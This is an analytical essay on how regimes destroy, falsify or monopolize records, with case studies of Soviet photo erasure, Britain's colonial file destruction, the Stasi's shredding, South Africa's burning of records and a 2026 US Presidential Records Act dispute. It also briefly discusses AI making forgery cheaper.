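# Destroying, Falsifying and Monopolizing Records as a Step Toward Permanent Rule

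## How records constrain rulers

People in power control records by deciding which documents, images and figures about their rule survive, what these contain and who may see them. Rulers have burned archives, retouched photographs, published false statistics and forbidden others to collect their own. The essay *AI is Coming for the Past, too* (Shapiro and Mattmann, New York Times, 2024) mentions Stalin's removal of executed comrades from photographs and Slovenia's erasure of more than 18,000 people from its registry of residents in 1992. Many such acts have a limited aim, such as hiding a killing. The larger question is whether enough control over records could make rule permanent, so that no election, revolt, split among the leaders, court or outside pressure could end it.

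A *record* is a document, image, data entry or recording that someone makes in the course of events and keeps as evidence of them, such as a desk officer's note of a detainee's name and hour of arrival. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary links records to both human memory and accountability, and accountability gives a ruler reason to worry. An *archive* is a body of records that someone keeps for later use, with information on where each came from, such as forty years of police logbooks labelled by station. A *registry* is an official list whose entries create or prove legal status. For example, a family can sell its house because the land register names them as the owners.

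*Official statistics* are figures, such as a ministry's monthly count of deaths, that a state body compiles and publishes about the population, the economy or public health. The first of the UN Statistics Division's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* is that these figures serve the government, the economy and the public, and that agencies should release them impartially.

*Provenance* is the documented origin of a record and the history of who has held it. A transfer slip showing that a logbook went from a police station to the national archive in 1994 is part of the logbook's provenance. The glossary of InterPARES, a research project on digital records, defines provenance by the relationships between records and the people or organizations that created, kept and used them. An *independent copy* is a copy held by someone whom the ruler cannot order to change or destroy it, such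 as a scan of the logbook on a university's server abroad.

### Four uses against a ruler

People can use records against a ruler to learn that something is wrong, to find out that others know it too, to prove in court who did what, and to recover status or property afterwards.

When someone in a family dies or loses a job, the family can't tell from that one case whether it was bad luck or part of a pattern. That takes a count across many families, and on most subjects the state does the counting.

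People can know about a ruler's crimes without knowing that others know. A thousand workers may each be sure that the local prison kills people, yet all stay home because each expects to protest alone. A death toll in a newspaper, or a photograph they have all seen each other looking at, changes that expectation even if they learn nothing new about the prison. Political scientists have built formal models of protest on this change in expectations.

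In court, prosecutors must connect an act to a person, a place and a date, and judges must be able to trust the records behind the case. In one Guatemalan case of enforced disappearance, the prosecutor used more than 600 documents from the archives of the National Police, according to the UN human rights office's seminar report *Archives as a means to guarantee the right to the truth* (2011). The report also warns that if nobody keeps the chain of custody, the log of everyone who handled a record, courts may refuse the record and the public may stop believing it.

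For many victims, restoration is perhaps the most important use of records, though it is the least dramatic. In the same report's example, Latvia used its national archives to restore the names and personal information of many people.

Records can help people learn and coordinate while a ruler still holds power, but their use in trials and restitution mostly has to wait until he has lost it. OHCHR holds that the prosecutions, institutional reforms, truth-seeking and reparations that states undertake after a period of repression all rely on archives. This strongly supports the value of records after a regime has fallen, but offers much weaker support for the idea that records bring regimes down.

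### A death in prison

This case is invented, though international rules provide for several of the records in it. Police arrest a bus mechanic at his depot after a strike, and a desk officer enters him in the arrest log. Nine days later he is dead, and the prison doctor signs a death certificate giving heart failure as the cause. The city hospital's morgue, which takes the prison's dead, counts eleven bodies from the prison that month instead of the usual two. When the family gets the mechanic's body back, his sister photographs the marks on his wrists.

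If the arrest log is missing, proof in court fails first, because the police can deny that they ever held the detainee. The UN General Assembly's *International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance* (2006) covers cases in which agents of the state detain someone and then refuse to acknowledge it or conceal the person's fate. States that join the convention must keep a register with each detainee's identity, the time and place of arrest, the authority that ordered it, details of the detainee's health and, after a death, its cause and the destination of the remains. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2015), which do not bind states, add that staff should note any visible injuries on admission. That entry could be decisive, because if a detainee arrived unhurt, marks later found on his wrists date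 from his time in custody.

OHCHR's *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), a UN manual for investigators, sets out a general presumption that the state is responsible when someone dies in its custody. In some circumstances, for example where the dead person was a political opponent or was injured in custody, the state has to prove the contrary. If a court applies this rule, missing paperwork about the death weakens the government's case. But somebody must first show that the state was holding the person, and the custody log is the simplest way to do that.

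Restoration requires a death certificate. Without one, the mechanic's widow may be unable to claim his pension, inherit the flat or remarry, because the law treats her husband as merely absent. The disappearance convention obliges states to settle the legal position of such relatives in welfare, financial matters, family law and property. The OHCHR manual mentions one way to do this, a certificate of absence due to enforced disappearance.

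Losing the hospital count does no harm to the widow's claim, and little to a prosecution over this one death. But it keeps people from discovering that something is wrong in the prison as a whole, because each of the eleven families that buried a man may think its own case is an exception.

The photograph has its effect when people share it. When the other mechanics look at it together at the funeral, each learns what the others have seen. If the police seize the sister's phone before then, the men may still suspect the truth, but none of them will know whether the others suspect it too.

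In practice, one record can often stand in for another. The photograph would also help a prosecutor, and a workmate who watched the arrest could testify to it without any log. So a ruler who wants to be safe has to think about all the records.

### What a later investigator finds

Suppose that an investigator reopens the mechanic's case twenty years later. What she meets depends on what the regime did to the records.

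When officials destroy a log, they leave a gap in the evidence, but an investigator can sometimes tell where the gap begins and ends. The UN prison rules allow a prison to keep its files in a registration book with numbered and signed pages, and a missing page in such a book is a clue to when something happened. Investigators have also worked around far larger gaps. OHCHR reports that Memoria Abierta, an Argentine human rights group, used blueprints, witness statements and reconstructions from memory to show that demolished buildings had served as secret detention centres.

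Falsification gives the investigator a wrong answer. The certificate has the right stamp and the doctor's real signature, but it lists heart failure as the cause of death. Participants in the OHCHR seminar distinguished a document's authenticity from its veracity for this reason, since the files of state security services are authentic but much of their content may be false. An expert on paper and ink cannot determine whether the stated cause of death is true. The investigator needs another record to compare with the certificate, and the sister's photograph would do.

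Withholding records delays prosecutions, because the records still exist but investigators cannot read them. In Guatemala the armed forces selected only 11,000 documents for a declassification committee to review. A later government can end the delay, but witnesses die in the meantime and suspects grow too old for trial.

Monopolization means that the state uses law or force to stop anyone else from collecting, holding or publishing certain information. If the regime had forbidden the hospital to release its count and the family to take pictures, the investigator would have only the certificate and nothing to compare it with. This makes falsification much safer, because nobody can check even a crude lie. But a monopoly is hard to enforce. In Chile, human rights groups built their own archives during the dictatorship, and according to OHCHR these became the primary documentation available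 to the truth and reconciliation commission, the official inquiry into the dictatorship's abuses.

International standards address the first three operations more directly than monopolization. *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (Orentlicher 2005), written for the UN Commission on Human Rights, calls for penalties for removing, destroying, concealing or falsifying archives. The disappearance convention requires sanctions for officials who fail to record a detention, enter information they should know to be inaccurate, or refuse to provide information about a detention. Neither list mentions states that forbid others to keep records. The closest provision is a separate article of the convention, which guarantees people the right to form organizations that try to establish what happened to the disappeared.

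### The claim to be tested

The claim is that by controlling all records, a regime can prevent people from reversing its rule. To reverse it, people must know what the regime has done, act together, and then prove and repair the harm, and each of these steps depends on records.

The argument is partly right but loose in several places. "Depends on" is too strong, because hungry people don't need a statistics office to know that food has run out, and witnesses remember. "Every record" sets a very high bar, since a single photograph on a phone abroad is enough to break the monopoly. "Reversal" conflates the removal of rulers with their punishment. Orentlicher ties the destruction and falsification of archives to impunity, which she defines as the impossibility, in law or in fact, of bringing perpetrators to account. Impunity is less than permanent rule, since a general who has burned his files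 may live unpunished under an elected government, and may even have left office more willingly because he had less to fear from a trial.

The ways a ruler can lose power also differ in how much they depend on records. A court can do little without evidence. An opposition party disputing an election needs the tallies from polling stations, and foreign governments weighing sanctions need evidence that has left the country. A split among the regime's leaders probably depends on records least, because ministers and generals know a good deal from their daily work. A regime that survived a crisis because nobody could show what it had done would support the claim that controlling records helps rulers stay in power. Regimes that controlled their records tightly and fell anyway would count against it.

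Artificial intelligence has revived the claim, mostly because it makes forgery cheaper. Forgers have always been able to fake old photographs, newspaper stories and title deeds, but Shapiro and Mattmann argue that such fakes become much harder to counter once near-perfect ones are cheap. They add that genuine records also become easier to cast doubt on, because older material has no watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a digital file came from. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) raises the possibility that autocratic regimes will use synthetic pictures in the style of a given period to rewrite their own history.

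Historians disagree about how much AI changes the problem of forgery. In Index on Censorship's *History is being written by the AI victors* (2025), Romila Thapar, a historian of India, predicts the mass forging of documents, while Peter Frankopan of Oxford answers that forgery is as old as writing and that historians can learn the skills to deal with it. Frankopan is right that forgery is old, but AI could still make it cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes the general point that AI systems extend the reach of authoritarian practices, reduce their cost and obscure accountability, though they do not originate them. Even mass forgery, however, would not give a ruler control of all records, because it would leave independent copies intact.

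### The regime's own need for true records

A government that destroyed or falsified all its records would soon be unable to govern. Tax offices need to know people's real incomes, and armies need to know how many soldiers they have. Henry Metcalfe, an early writer on management quoted by the Society of American Archivists, wrote that "administration without records is like music without notes." It can go a little way by ear, but it leaves nothing for the future. Under the UN prison rules, the same files that document injuries and deaths should yield reliable data on occupancy, so a prison service that hides a prisoner's death also miscounts the prisoners it has to feed.

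Rulers can try to escape this by keeping true figures for themselves and publishing false ones. But the true figures still exist, and clerks have seen them. They may also become less accurate over time, because officials who learn that their superiors reward good numbers have a strong incentive to report them. Withholding and monopolizing records do a ruler less harm, because the state keeps collecting information and only stops sharing it, though it loses the outsiders who might have caught its officials' errors. A regime that plans to stay in power would therefore probably prefer keeping records secret to burning them, and would burn them mainly when it expects to lose power and has no further use for them.

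A government's own need for records protects some of them far better than others. No finance ministry needs a twenty-year-old arrest log. But routine administrative records can also contain evidence of abuses. Participants in the OHCHR seminar noted that where security forces refused access to their files, prosecutors could turn to military hospital documents and pension fund records instead. A state has to record who served, and when, to pay its officers' pensions.

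## Erasing people from photographs and books in the Soviet Union

When Stalin's police arrested a prominent official in the 1930s, censors tried to remove his books from libraries and his photographs from albums, museums and private homes. If they wanted to keep a picture, they altered it to remove him. The British designer David King printed many original photographs beside their altered versions in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997), which has made this probably the best-known case of a government falsifying images.

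The erasure usually came after the victim's political defeat. Leon Trotsky, who led the Red Army in the civil war and became Stalin's main rival, lost his post as war commissar in 1925, and the government expelled him from the country in January 1929. *Virtual Reality* (Waschik, 2010), a study of Soviet image policy, found that official albums still printed old photographs of him until shortly before his expulsion. So Stalin did not beat Trotsky by controlling photographs. At most, controlling pictures and books helped Stalin and his successors keep power they already had.

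### From the arrest to the library shelf

The Soviet government founded Glavlit, its main censorship office, in 1922. Glavlit's statute, reproduced in *The Last Published Statute on Censorship* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), let it confiscate works, ban editions, close publishing houses and license imported literature and pictures. From 1931 Glavlit removed the names of Trotsky and two other fallen leaders, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, from the forewords and footnotes of reissued books. It began removing their own works from libraries after an assassin killed the Leningrad party chief, Sergei Kirov, in December 1934. Early in 1935 the head of Glavlit ordered local censors to confiscate "Trotskyist-Zinovievist" literature from libraries and bookshops, along with any leaflets, posters and portraits showing these men.

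Local officials went further than he had asked. By June 1935 the Orgburo, the committee that ran the Communist Party's organization, had complained of an uncontrolled purge in which people looted and destroyed books. It limited removals to an unpublished list of 43 entries, which Tarih-Siyaset-Ekonomi's *A list of shame* (2025) reprints. The first entry covers all of Trotsky's books, but most of the others name a single title, such as Zinoviev's *Leninism* of 1926. Glavlit and the secret police (NKVD) were to supervise the removals together.

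The removals became less precise in 1936, when Glavlit made its lists of banned books public to get help, and librarians, booksellers and teachers started to purge their own shelves. To be safe, they also removed harmless textbooks, books by ministers still in office and even Marxist classics. The arrests of 1937 came so fast that Glavlit mostly stopped listing titles and sent out only the names of people in disgrace, leaving local censors to guess what to remove. Then the police arrested Glavlit's own head, Sergei Ingulov, and the office had to reverse some of its earlier bans, now condemned as sabotage, while issuing new ones. In March 1938 it made the lists secret again.

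By the end of that year, censors had destroyed well over 10,000 titles by more than 3,500 authors. Waschik takes these figures from Glavlit's own report and thinks the true number was much higher, because nobody counted the books that libraries pulped as "outdated".

Between 1938 and 1948, Soviet censors marked all the works of more than 1,000 people for removal, according to a secret list partly translated in ibiblio's *List of Persons*. Removals continued after Stalin's death. In December 1974 the Russian republic's culture ministry was still passing on Glavlit orders to remove books, and dissidents published one of its circulars in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Official Documents, March ’75* (1975). By 1981 shops could not sell a 1952 pamphlet, printed in 200,000 copies, that praised Stalin's writing on nationalities, according to Istmat's *Spisok knig, ne podlezhashchih rasprostraneniyu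 v knigotorgovoy seti* (1981).

### Two photographs and their versions

A retoucher could remove someone from a photograph by cutting or scraping the figure out of a print with a scalpel, airbrushing background over the gap and photographing the result to make a new negative. A print of Kirov and another leader on top of Lenin's mausoleum survives with crosses on the heads the retoucher was to remove, and the finished version survives too. Cropping was easier when the unwanted person stood near an edge. Staff also made montages by cutting out figures and rearranging them. In the press picture of Stalin's funeral in 1953, they moved the leaders closer together and changed their order to match their rank.

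On 5 May 1920 Lenin spoke from a wooden platform in Moscow to troops leaving for the Polish front. The photographer, probably Grigory Goldshtein, caught him leaning out over the crowd, with Trotsky and Kamenev on the steps beside him. Waschik has traced how the scene appeared in print over seventy years:

| Year | Publication | What readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | The magazine *Krasnaya Niva* | The photograph, slightly trimmed, with both men on the steps |
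| 1927 | An album of 100 photographs of Lenin | Another frame from the same series, with Trotsky facing the crowd |
| 1934 | The album *Lenin in Fine Art* | A black-and-white reproduction of a 1933 painting by Isaak Brodsky, without the two men |
| 1970 | A collection for Lenin's centenary | Only the left half of the photograph |
| 1974 | Another album of Lenin photographs | The wider scene, with empty steps painted in |
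| 1990 | A new collection of Lenin photographs | The original |

Brodsky's 1934 picture is easy to mistake for a photograph. He kept Goldshtein's viewpoint but turned the whole crowd towards Lenin, added flags and raised Lenin's arms in a gesture that appears in none of the photographs. The party leadership had planned to publish every surviving photograph of Lenin that year, but the book did not appear in the 1930s because nobody could agree on which pictures were politically acceptable.

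The first version with empty steps in Waschik's history dates from 1974, 21 years after Stalin died, although the caption in NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* calls this image one of the earliest examples of Stalinist retouching. Earlier versions may exist, but the dated publications suggest that Stalin's censors handled this photograph mostly by not printing it. Editors marking Lenin's centenary in 1970 wanted more natural pictures of him, which meant using the originals, so they had to deal with Trotsky's presence.

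The second photograph changed much faster. A caption from Cal State LA dates it to 22 April 1937. It shows Stalin beside the Moscow-Volga Canal with two senior colleagues and Nikolai Yezhov, the NKVD chief who was running the mass arrests. Yezhov soon fell from favour, and an NKVD executioner shot him in 1940. That same year, a Moscow album called *Stalin* carried the picture without him, according to the catalogue entry for The Met's *Kliment Voroshilov, Vyacheslav Molotov, and Joseph Stalin on the Moscow-Volga Canal, Moscow*. The retoucher had filled his place with canal water.

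Robert Conquest, a historian of Stalin's terror writing for the Hoover Institution, pointed out that Trotsky and Kamenev stayed in Soviet history as villains, supposedly agents of Hitler, and still appeared in cartoons, while Yezhov and several other members of Stalin's leadership disappeared from print for decades. Conquest complained that supposedly well-informed Western admirers of the Soviet system failed to notice, which is some evidence that the erasure worked.

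He also found a case in which editors disguised someone instead of erasing him. In 1964, when the authorities were about to clear the name of Faizulla Khodzhayev, an Uzbek leader shot in 1938, a local party history printed an old group photograph with him in the front row. A large beard that he never had covered most of his face.

### Ink and scissors at home

Soviet citizens did much of the defacing themselves because they feared being caught with banned material. The Photographers' Gallery's *David King* (2005) tells of the artist Alexander Rodchenko, who designed *Ten Years of Uzbekistan*, an album that a state publisher issued in Russian in 1934 and in Uzbek in 1935. Two years later Stalin purged the Uzbek leadership and the album became illegal. Rodchenko blacked out the faces in his own copy with India ink. According to Rauner Library's *10 Let Uzbekistan* (2014), Dartmouth College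 has a copy, apparently from a later printing, with the purged officials neatly cut out. Even Anastas Mikoyan, a member of Stalin's inner circle, blackened figures in his private papers.

It is harder to say why people kept mutilated photographs instead of burning them. Denis Skopin studied 57 such group pictures and thinks their owners valued them too much to throw them away. History News Network's review *A Historian of Photographic Defacement in the USSR Faces His Own Erasure* (2023) offers another possible reason, that a scratched-out face served as proof of loyalty. Changes to family pictures were often gentler. Someone might paint a curtain over a relative, perhaps to protect him. In *Photography and Political Repressions in Stalin’s Russia*, Oushakine (2023) warns that readers could easily question such psychological readings. The caution is fair because frightened and angry owners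 could leave much the same ink marks.

### Rewriting the texts

The *Short Course*, the official party history published in 1938, supplied the story that the altered pictures had to fit. Work on it began in 1935, and Stalin edited much of it himself. It presented the party's path as the only possible one and reduced Trotsky to a marginal figure and a criminal. Editors also altered schoolbooks. When Marshal Blyukher fell from favor, the editors of a 1938 history textbook replaced his portrait with another soldier's and deleted every reference to him.

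Trotsky, in exile, had already answered earlier official histories in *The Stalin School of Falsification*, published in Russian in Berlin in 1932 and in English in 1937, before the *Short Course* appeared. He compared the new accounts with older documents, including Stalin's own words. In 1918 Stalin had written warmly of Trotsky's part in the revolution, but by 1924 he was denying that it had been anything special. Trotsky was not a neutral witness, but readers with access to the 1918 text could check for themselves what Stalin had written.

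Encyclopedias were harder to keep consistent because they took years to publish. The American magazine *Time* reported that the first volume of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, in 1926, named a board of 14 editors. By volume 37, in 1938, only the chief editor's name was left, and anyone with both volumes could see which names were missing.

Subscribers to a later edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* already owned a volume with an admiring article about Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, who fell from power in 1953, a few months after Stalin's death. The publisher wrote to them in early 1954, according to the American editor Abraham Brumberg. The letter, which Time quoted, recommended that they cut out pages 21 to 24 and Beria's portrait with scissors or a razor blade, leave a margin, and paste in the enclosed pages. The entry on the Bering Sea in these new pages was roughly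 ten times longer than before and had four added photographs, according to iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial*. The correction depended on thousands of subscribers making the change themselves, and the letter drew their attention to the article it was meant to remove.

### Who directed the work

The publisher of King's book says that retouchers removed purged rivals on Stalin's orders. This is true of some material. In May 1938 the head of the state film committee asked Stalin whether cinemas could keep showing two films of his speeches that also showed people since denounced as enemies. Stalin allowed it until the end of the election campaign. In most cases Glavlit drew up the lists from party information and newspaper reports, and a department of the party's Central Committee approved them. Editors, librarians, museum staff and frightened owners then carried out the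 removals. Waschik concludes that the leadership claimed total control but never achieved it. The Orgburo's complaint of 1935 supports him, since Moscow had chosen the targets but could not control how far people went.

The purpose of the retouching is less certain. Much of it was crude, and in New Zealand Geographic's *Time machine* King wonders whether the authorities wanted readers to notice, as a warning. Waschik argues instead that altered pictures must stay believable to guide what people see. Both could be right, because a blacked-out face in a library book frightens people in a way that a smoothly retouched stretch of canal does not. The files that might settle the question are incomplete because, according to the University of Warsaw, the NKVD destroyed a significant part of Glavlit's archive.

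### Why the originals survived

King began collecting after a visit to Moscow in 1970. In the photo files he asked to see, the boxes for the letter T held Tolstoy and Turgenev but no Trotsky, he recalled in a passage quoted in Index on Censorship's *The Commissar Vanishes* (2017). He built contacts in Russia, eastern Europe, the United States and Mexico, according to Wallpaper's *Red lines*, and eventually owned more than 250,000 items, which the Tate galleries in Britain acquired in 2016. After he photographed Rodchenko's inked album in 1984, it took him many years to find a clean copy.

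He could succeed because publishers had printed the originals in the 1920s, before anyone wanted to get rid of them. Adams (2014) makes this point about King's book as a whole in *The vanished and the defaced*. Some copies were also abroad, where the censors couldn't reach them. The International Institute of Social History's *Calendar sheet. V.I. Lenin making a speech on Sverdlov Square in Moscow* (1920) still shows Trotsky and Kamenev on the steps. Conquest thought that if the altered version of a picture had been the only one to survive, researchers would doubtless have accepted it.

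The Soviet state also saved originals. In 1938, with the book purge out of control, Glavlit approved closed stores in the large museums and libraries, where staff locked up banned material instead of destroying it. Goldshtein's negatives survived in the party's closed archive, so the editors could print them in 1990. This fits the expectation that a government that plans to stay in power is more likely to hide records than burn them.

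The state did not have enough labour to destroy every banned book and picture, because someone had to find each copy and then cut, ink or pulp it by hand. In 1937 officials considered inspecting party members' private libraries but dropped the idea as unworkable. They also gave up a plan to check all 400,000 libraries that might hold banned books. In the autumn of 1938, nearly ten years after Trotsky's expulsion, inspectors at the Museum of the Revolution in Moscow still found about 600 portraits, photographs and negatives of him among some 300,000 uncatalogued documents. Meanwhile, other censors were holding posters up to the light to look for his profile in the folds of banners.

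Films already showing abroad were the hardest to alter. In early 1938, the Soviet film export agency told the Central Committee that it could not realistically recut them. Officials still considered sending trained staff from the trade missions to recut each cinema print. The staff would have had to change 404 passages in films from 1937 alone.

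## Destroying state records before power changes hands

Officials who are about to lose power have most of the papers that could incriminate them in their own offices, unpublished. Those papers are easier to destroy than the books and photographs that Stalin's censors had to hunt for after shops had sold them all over the country, but the officials have little time. In Kenya before independence in 1963, in East Germany as communist rule collapsed, and in South Africa before the first democratic election in 1994, officials burned, shredded or tore up records that their successors might have used against them. Argentina's generals also ordered files destroyed before they gave up power in 1983.

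Destroying records could not keep these rulers in office, but it could shield individuals from prosecution.

### Britain's instructions to its colonies

Destroying records takes up to four stages. Officials pick out the incriminating files, choose a way to destroy them, and either certify the destruction or hide it. Then they have to change the indexes, since the next government could otherwise use them to find out which files had existed.

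In May 1961 Iain Macleod, Britain's colonial secretary, listed the kinds of papers that colonial officials should not hand over at independence. They included anything that might embarrass the British government, its police, soldiers, officials or informers, or expose intelligence sources, and anything that ministers in the new government might use unethically. Historians call the program Operation Legacy. In East Africa, officials sorted their papers into "legacy" files, which the new government would inherit, and "watch" files, which only British officials of European descent could handle.

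Staff could burn the watch files if they broke up the ashes, or sink them in weighted crates in deep water without currents, far from the coast. They sent other files to London. The legacy files were not to include any reference to the watch series. An officer who removed a watch file from a run of legacy files was supposed to put a dummy file in its place.

Officers also filled in certificates of destruction so that their superiors knew the work was done. Some of these certificates survived, which undid some of the secrecy.

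In 2009 five elderly Kenyans sued the British government over torture in detention camps during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. Historians helping their lawyers knew that officials had flown files out of Kenya at independence, but no public archive had them. In January 2011 the Foreign Office admitted it held about 1,500 Kenyan files at Hanslope Park, a secure government site in Buckinghamshire. They were among some 8,800 files from 37 former colonies stored there. The Kenyan papers showed that senior officials had known about the abuse of detainees and that other files had been destroyed.

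The British government settled in June 2013, paying £19.9 million in compensation and costs for 5,228 Kenyans. It expressed regret but still denied legal liability. The National Archives eventually received about 20,000 of these colonial files. The files Britain burned are lost, and many former detainees died before the surviving ones were released. The secrecy lasted almost fifty years and ended because London had kept files it could have destroyed.

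### Torn paper in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, began destroying files in November 1989 on orders from its minister, Erich Mielke, and continued under his successor. When the shredders broke down, officers tore pages by hand and stuffed the pieces into sacks to pulp or burn later.

On 4 December 1989, people in Erfurt who suspected that the Stasi was burning files occupied its local office, and crowds in other cities soon did the same. Protesters entered the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. Citizens' committees then sealed rooms and guarded what was left, about 111 kilometres of shelved records and about 16,000 sacks of torn paper. The shelved records were later used to screen officials and to let people read their own files.

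A small team began to reassemble the torn pages by hand in 1995 and has put together more than 1.6 million pages from about 500 sacks. The Fraunhofer Institute in Berlin developed software to speed this up. Staff flattened the scraps and scanned both sides. The program used features such as paper colour, lines and handwriting to narrow down which scraps might fit together, then compared the shapes of their torn edges. The software worked, but preparing and scanning the scraps took far too long, and the pilot project ended after reassembling about 91,000 pages from about 23 sacks. Together the two methods have dealt with roughly 3% of the sacks. At the pace of the manual work the rest would take centuries, so tearing the pages was enough to keep most of them from being used.

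The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed much more. In February 1990 the round table, a forum of opposition groups and the old parties, let the branch dissolve itself, and its officers destroyed most of its files. But the CIA had obtained microfilm of the branch's card index, in circumstances that remain unclear, and by 2003 it had given Germany copies of the cards on Germans. Investigators could use these cards and other surviving data to match many agents' code names to their real names.

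### South Africa's furnaces and Russia's cards

In 1993 South Africa's cabinet gave the destruction of state records a legal form by approving guidelines under which departments could destroy classified papers, which the government sent out in a circular. Lawyers for Human Rights, a South African group, challenged the guidelines in court that year and got the government to agree to limits. Meanwhile, the National Intelligence Service was burning its own records. Its headquarters alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm over six to eight months in 1993, partly in a steelworks furnace in Pretoria.

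These figures come from the 1998 report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the official inquiry into abuses under apartheid. The commission found that the old government had destroyed records deliberately and systematically for years, and that some destruction continued after the election. Some files survived in other offices. The commission could also offer amnesty to perpetrators who fully disclosed political crimes, so it obtained testimony about killings for which the records were gone. However, many perpetrators never applied for amnesty and so had no reason to talk.

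In 2014, when no change of power was approaching, several Russian agencies, including the interior ministry and the security service, issued an unpublished order for archivists to destroy the cards that police archives kept on former prisoners once each prisoner would have turned 80. By then, that covered nearly everyone who had been an adult in the Gulag, Stalin's labour camps. The order became public in June 2018, after the researcher Sergei Prudovsky asked police in the Magadan region about one prisoner and learned that the prisoner's card was gone. Roman Romanov, the director of Moscow's Gulag museum, then raised the matter with the president's human rights council. The interior ministry denied destroying such records.

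It is unclear how many cards officials destroyed, and the order seems more like a routine retention rule than a cover-up. But destroying a card could erase the only record of which camps had held a prisoner and what became of him, because the authorities usually destroyed a released prisoner's personal file after a time.

### How many copies survive

Government records tend to exist in several copies. A police station reports to its headquarters, headquarters informs a ministry, and each office files its own copy. If a document has *k* copies, and each is destroyed with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that all of them are destroyed is *p*^*k*, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*^*k*.

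| Independent copies | 90% chance of losing each copy | 99% chance of losing each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

If a document exists in 20 independent copies and officials have a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, they will probably miss at least one. If that chance rises to 99%, they will probably destroy them all.

Having independent holders matters more to a document's survival than having many copies. If one authority controls all 20 copies and there is a 90% chance that its order destroys every one, the document has a 10% chance of surviving, the same as if there were a single copy. Moving one of the 20 to an outside holder with an independent 90% risk of losing it raises that chance to 19%. The CIA's microfilm was an outside copy of this kind, because nobody in East Berlin could order its destruction.

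Real cases fall between these extremes. One order may reach every police station, but some officers carry it out at once while others delay, or keep a file to protect themselves against their colleagues. An investigator also rarely needs one particular page. If officials destroy 99% of a million pages, 10,000 are left, and some of them may name the people responsible. But officials usually destroy the most incriminating pages first, so the remaining ones won't be a random sample.

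Centralized digital storage can make state records easier to destroy. A ministry may have dozens of backups, but they offer no protection if one administrator can delete them all along with the original. Deletion is also less likely than burning paper to draw a crowd, because it produces no smoke. Digital files can be safer than paper when copies leave the system, as when an official emails a document to another government or outsiders save a public web page before an agency takes it down, but this doesn't protect an internal memo that nobody forwards.

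### A law against destruction

A preservation law is meant to stop one authority from deciding alone which records to destroy. The United States has such a law for the White House because of Richard Nixon, who resigned in 1974 over the Watergate scandal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), Nixon reached an agreement with the official in charge of government property that let him take his office tapes and more than 40 million pages to California. The agreement explicitly allowed the tapes to be destroyed eventually. Congress passed a law to seize the tapes and papers, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made the official records of all future presidents public property.

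The Presidential Records Act leaves a sitting president in control of his records. He must document his official decisions and keep those records, but he may dispose of any that lack "administrative, historical, informational, or evidentiary value" after getting the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress may have a special interest in the records, the Archivist must notify Congress, and the president must wait at least 60 days. After that, the president may destroy them even if the Archivist objects. When the president leaves office, the Archivist takes over the remaining records. The public can generally request them after five years, or after twelve for some sensitive categories.

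*Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), an opinion issued on 1 April by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, declared the whole Act unconstitutional. By custom the executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding, though courts do not. The office argued that Congress can regulate agencies because it creates them, but that the Constitution itself created the presidency. It also argued that if Congress could take a president's papers, it could take those of Supreme Court justices too. The office relied as well on the practice of almost two centuries, in which presidents took their papers home and Congress negotiated for or bought the ones it wanted. It conceded that historical records were lost this way, but said Congress had long accepted the loss.

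The history is sound. A federal appeals court held that Nixon's papers were his property when Congress seized them, and in 2000 the government agreed to pay his estate $18 million. But the Presidential Records Act of 1978 applied only to future presidents, so every president it covers knew before taking office that the papers would not be his. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the Justice Department had not addressed the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for federal property, which may be the best basis for the Act. The Act also gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records. According to Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, scholars had published almost nothing that questioned the law before 2026.

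In a memo the next day, the White House counsel told staff to preserve material related to their work and said they could not permanently delete emails or files on the office network. The main exception was text messages, which staff had to keep only if they were the sole record of an official decision or action, or contained unique information. According to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a statement by a watchdog group that sued over the policy, the memo also encouraged staff to summarize their texts in an email or memo instead. A summary may leave out details an investigator would want, such as who hesitated or who gave the order first.

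Historians, advocates for journalists and watchdog groups sued. At a hearing on 13 May, a government lawyer could not tell the judge whether the White House would follow the Act before disposing of records (Foretek, 2026, *Judge Challenges DOJ On Trump Records Act Defiance*). A week later, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the challengers in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). He found the Act likely constitutional and saw a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully complying with it. The records in danger were messages on personal devices, records the president or vice president personally created, and anything the president threw away. Bates noted that the government had offered no evidence of the burden of compliance, and that its own memo imposed similar duties.

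Bates's preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, ordered White House staff to follow the Act and ignore the Justice Department's opinion and the memo. CBS News reported that it covered chief of staff Susie Wiles and her deputy Stephen Miller and took effect on 26 May. It did not cover President Trump or Vice President Vance, because courts generally cannot give a president orders about his official duties. Bates also refused to make staff tell the court if they saw the president destroy records. Staff must preserve what the president gives them, but the injunction does little to protect notes he writes and destroys himself.

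### The October appeal

The administration's appeal relied on two practical complaints, that record-keeping burdens the White House and that advisers will speak less frankly if the public may one day read their advice. The second has merit, since people do write more carefully when they expect readers. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked for George W. Bush, said in NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law, but that the existing provisions on congressional access and public disclosure raise constitutional problems. If he is right, that is a reason to strike down those provisions and keep the duty to preserve records.

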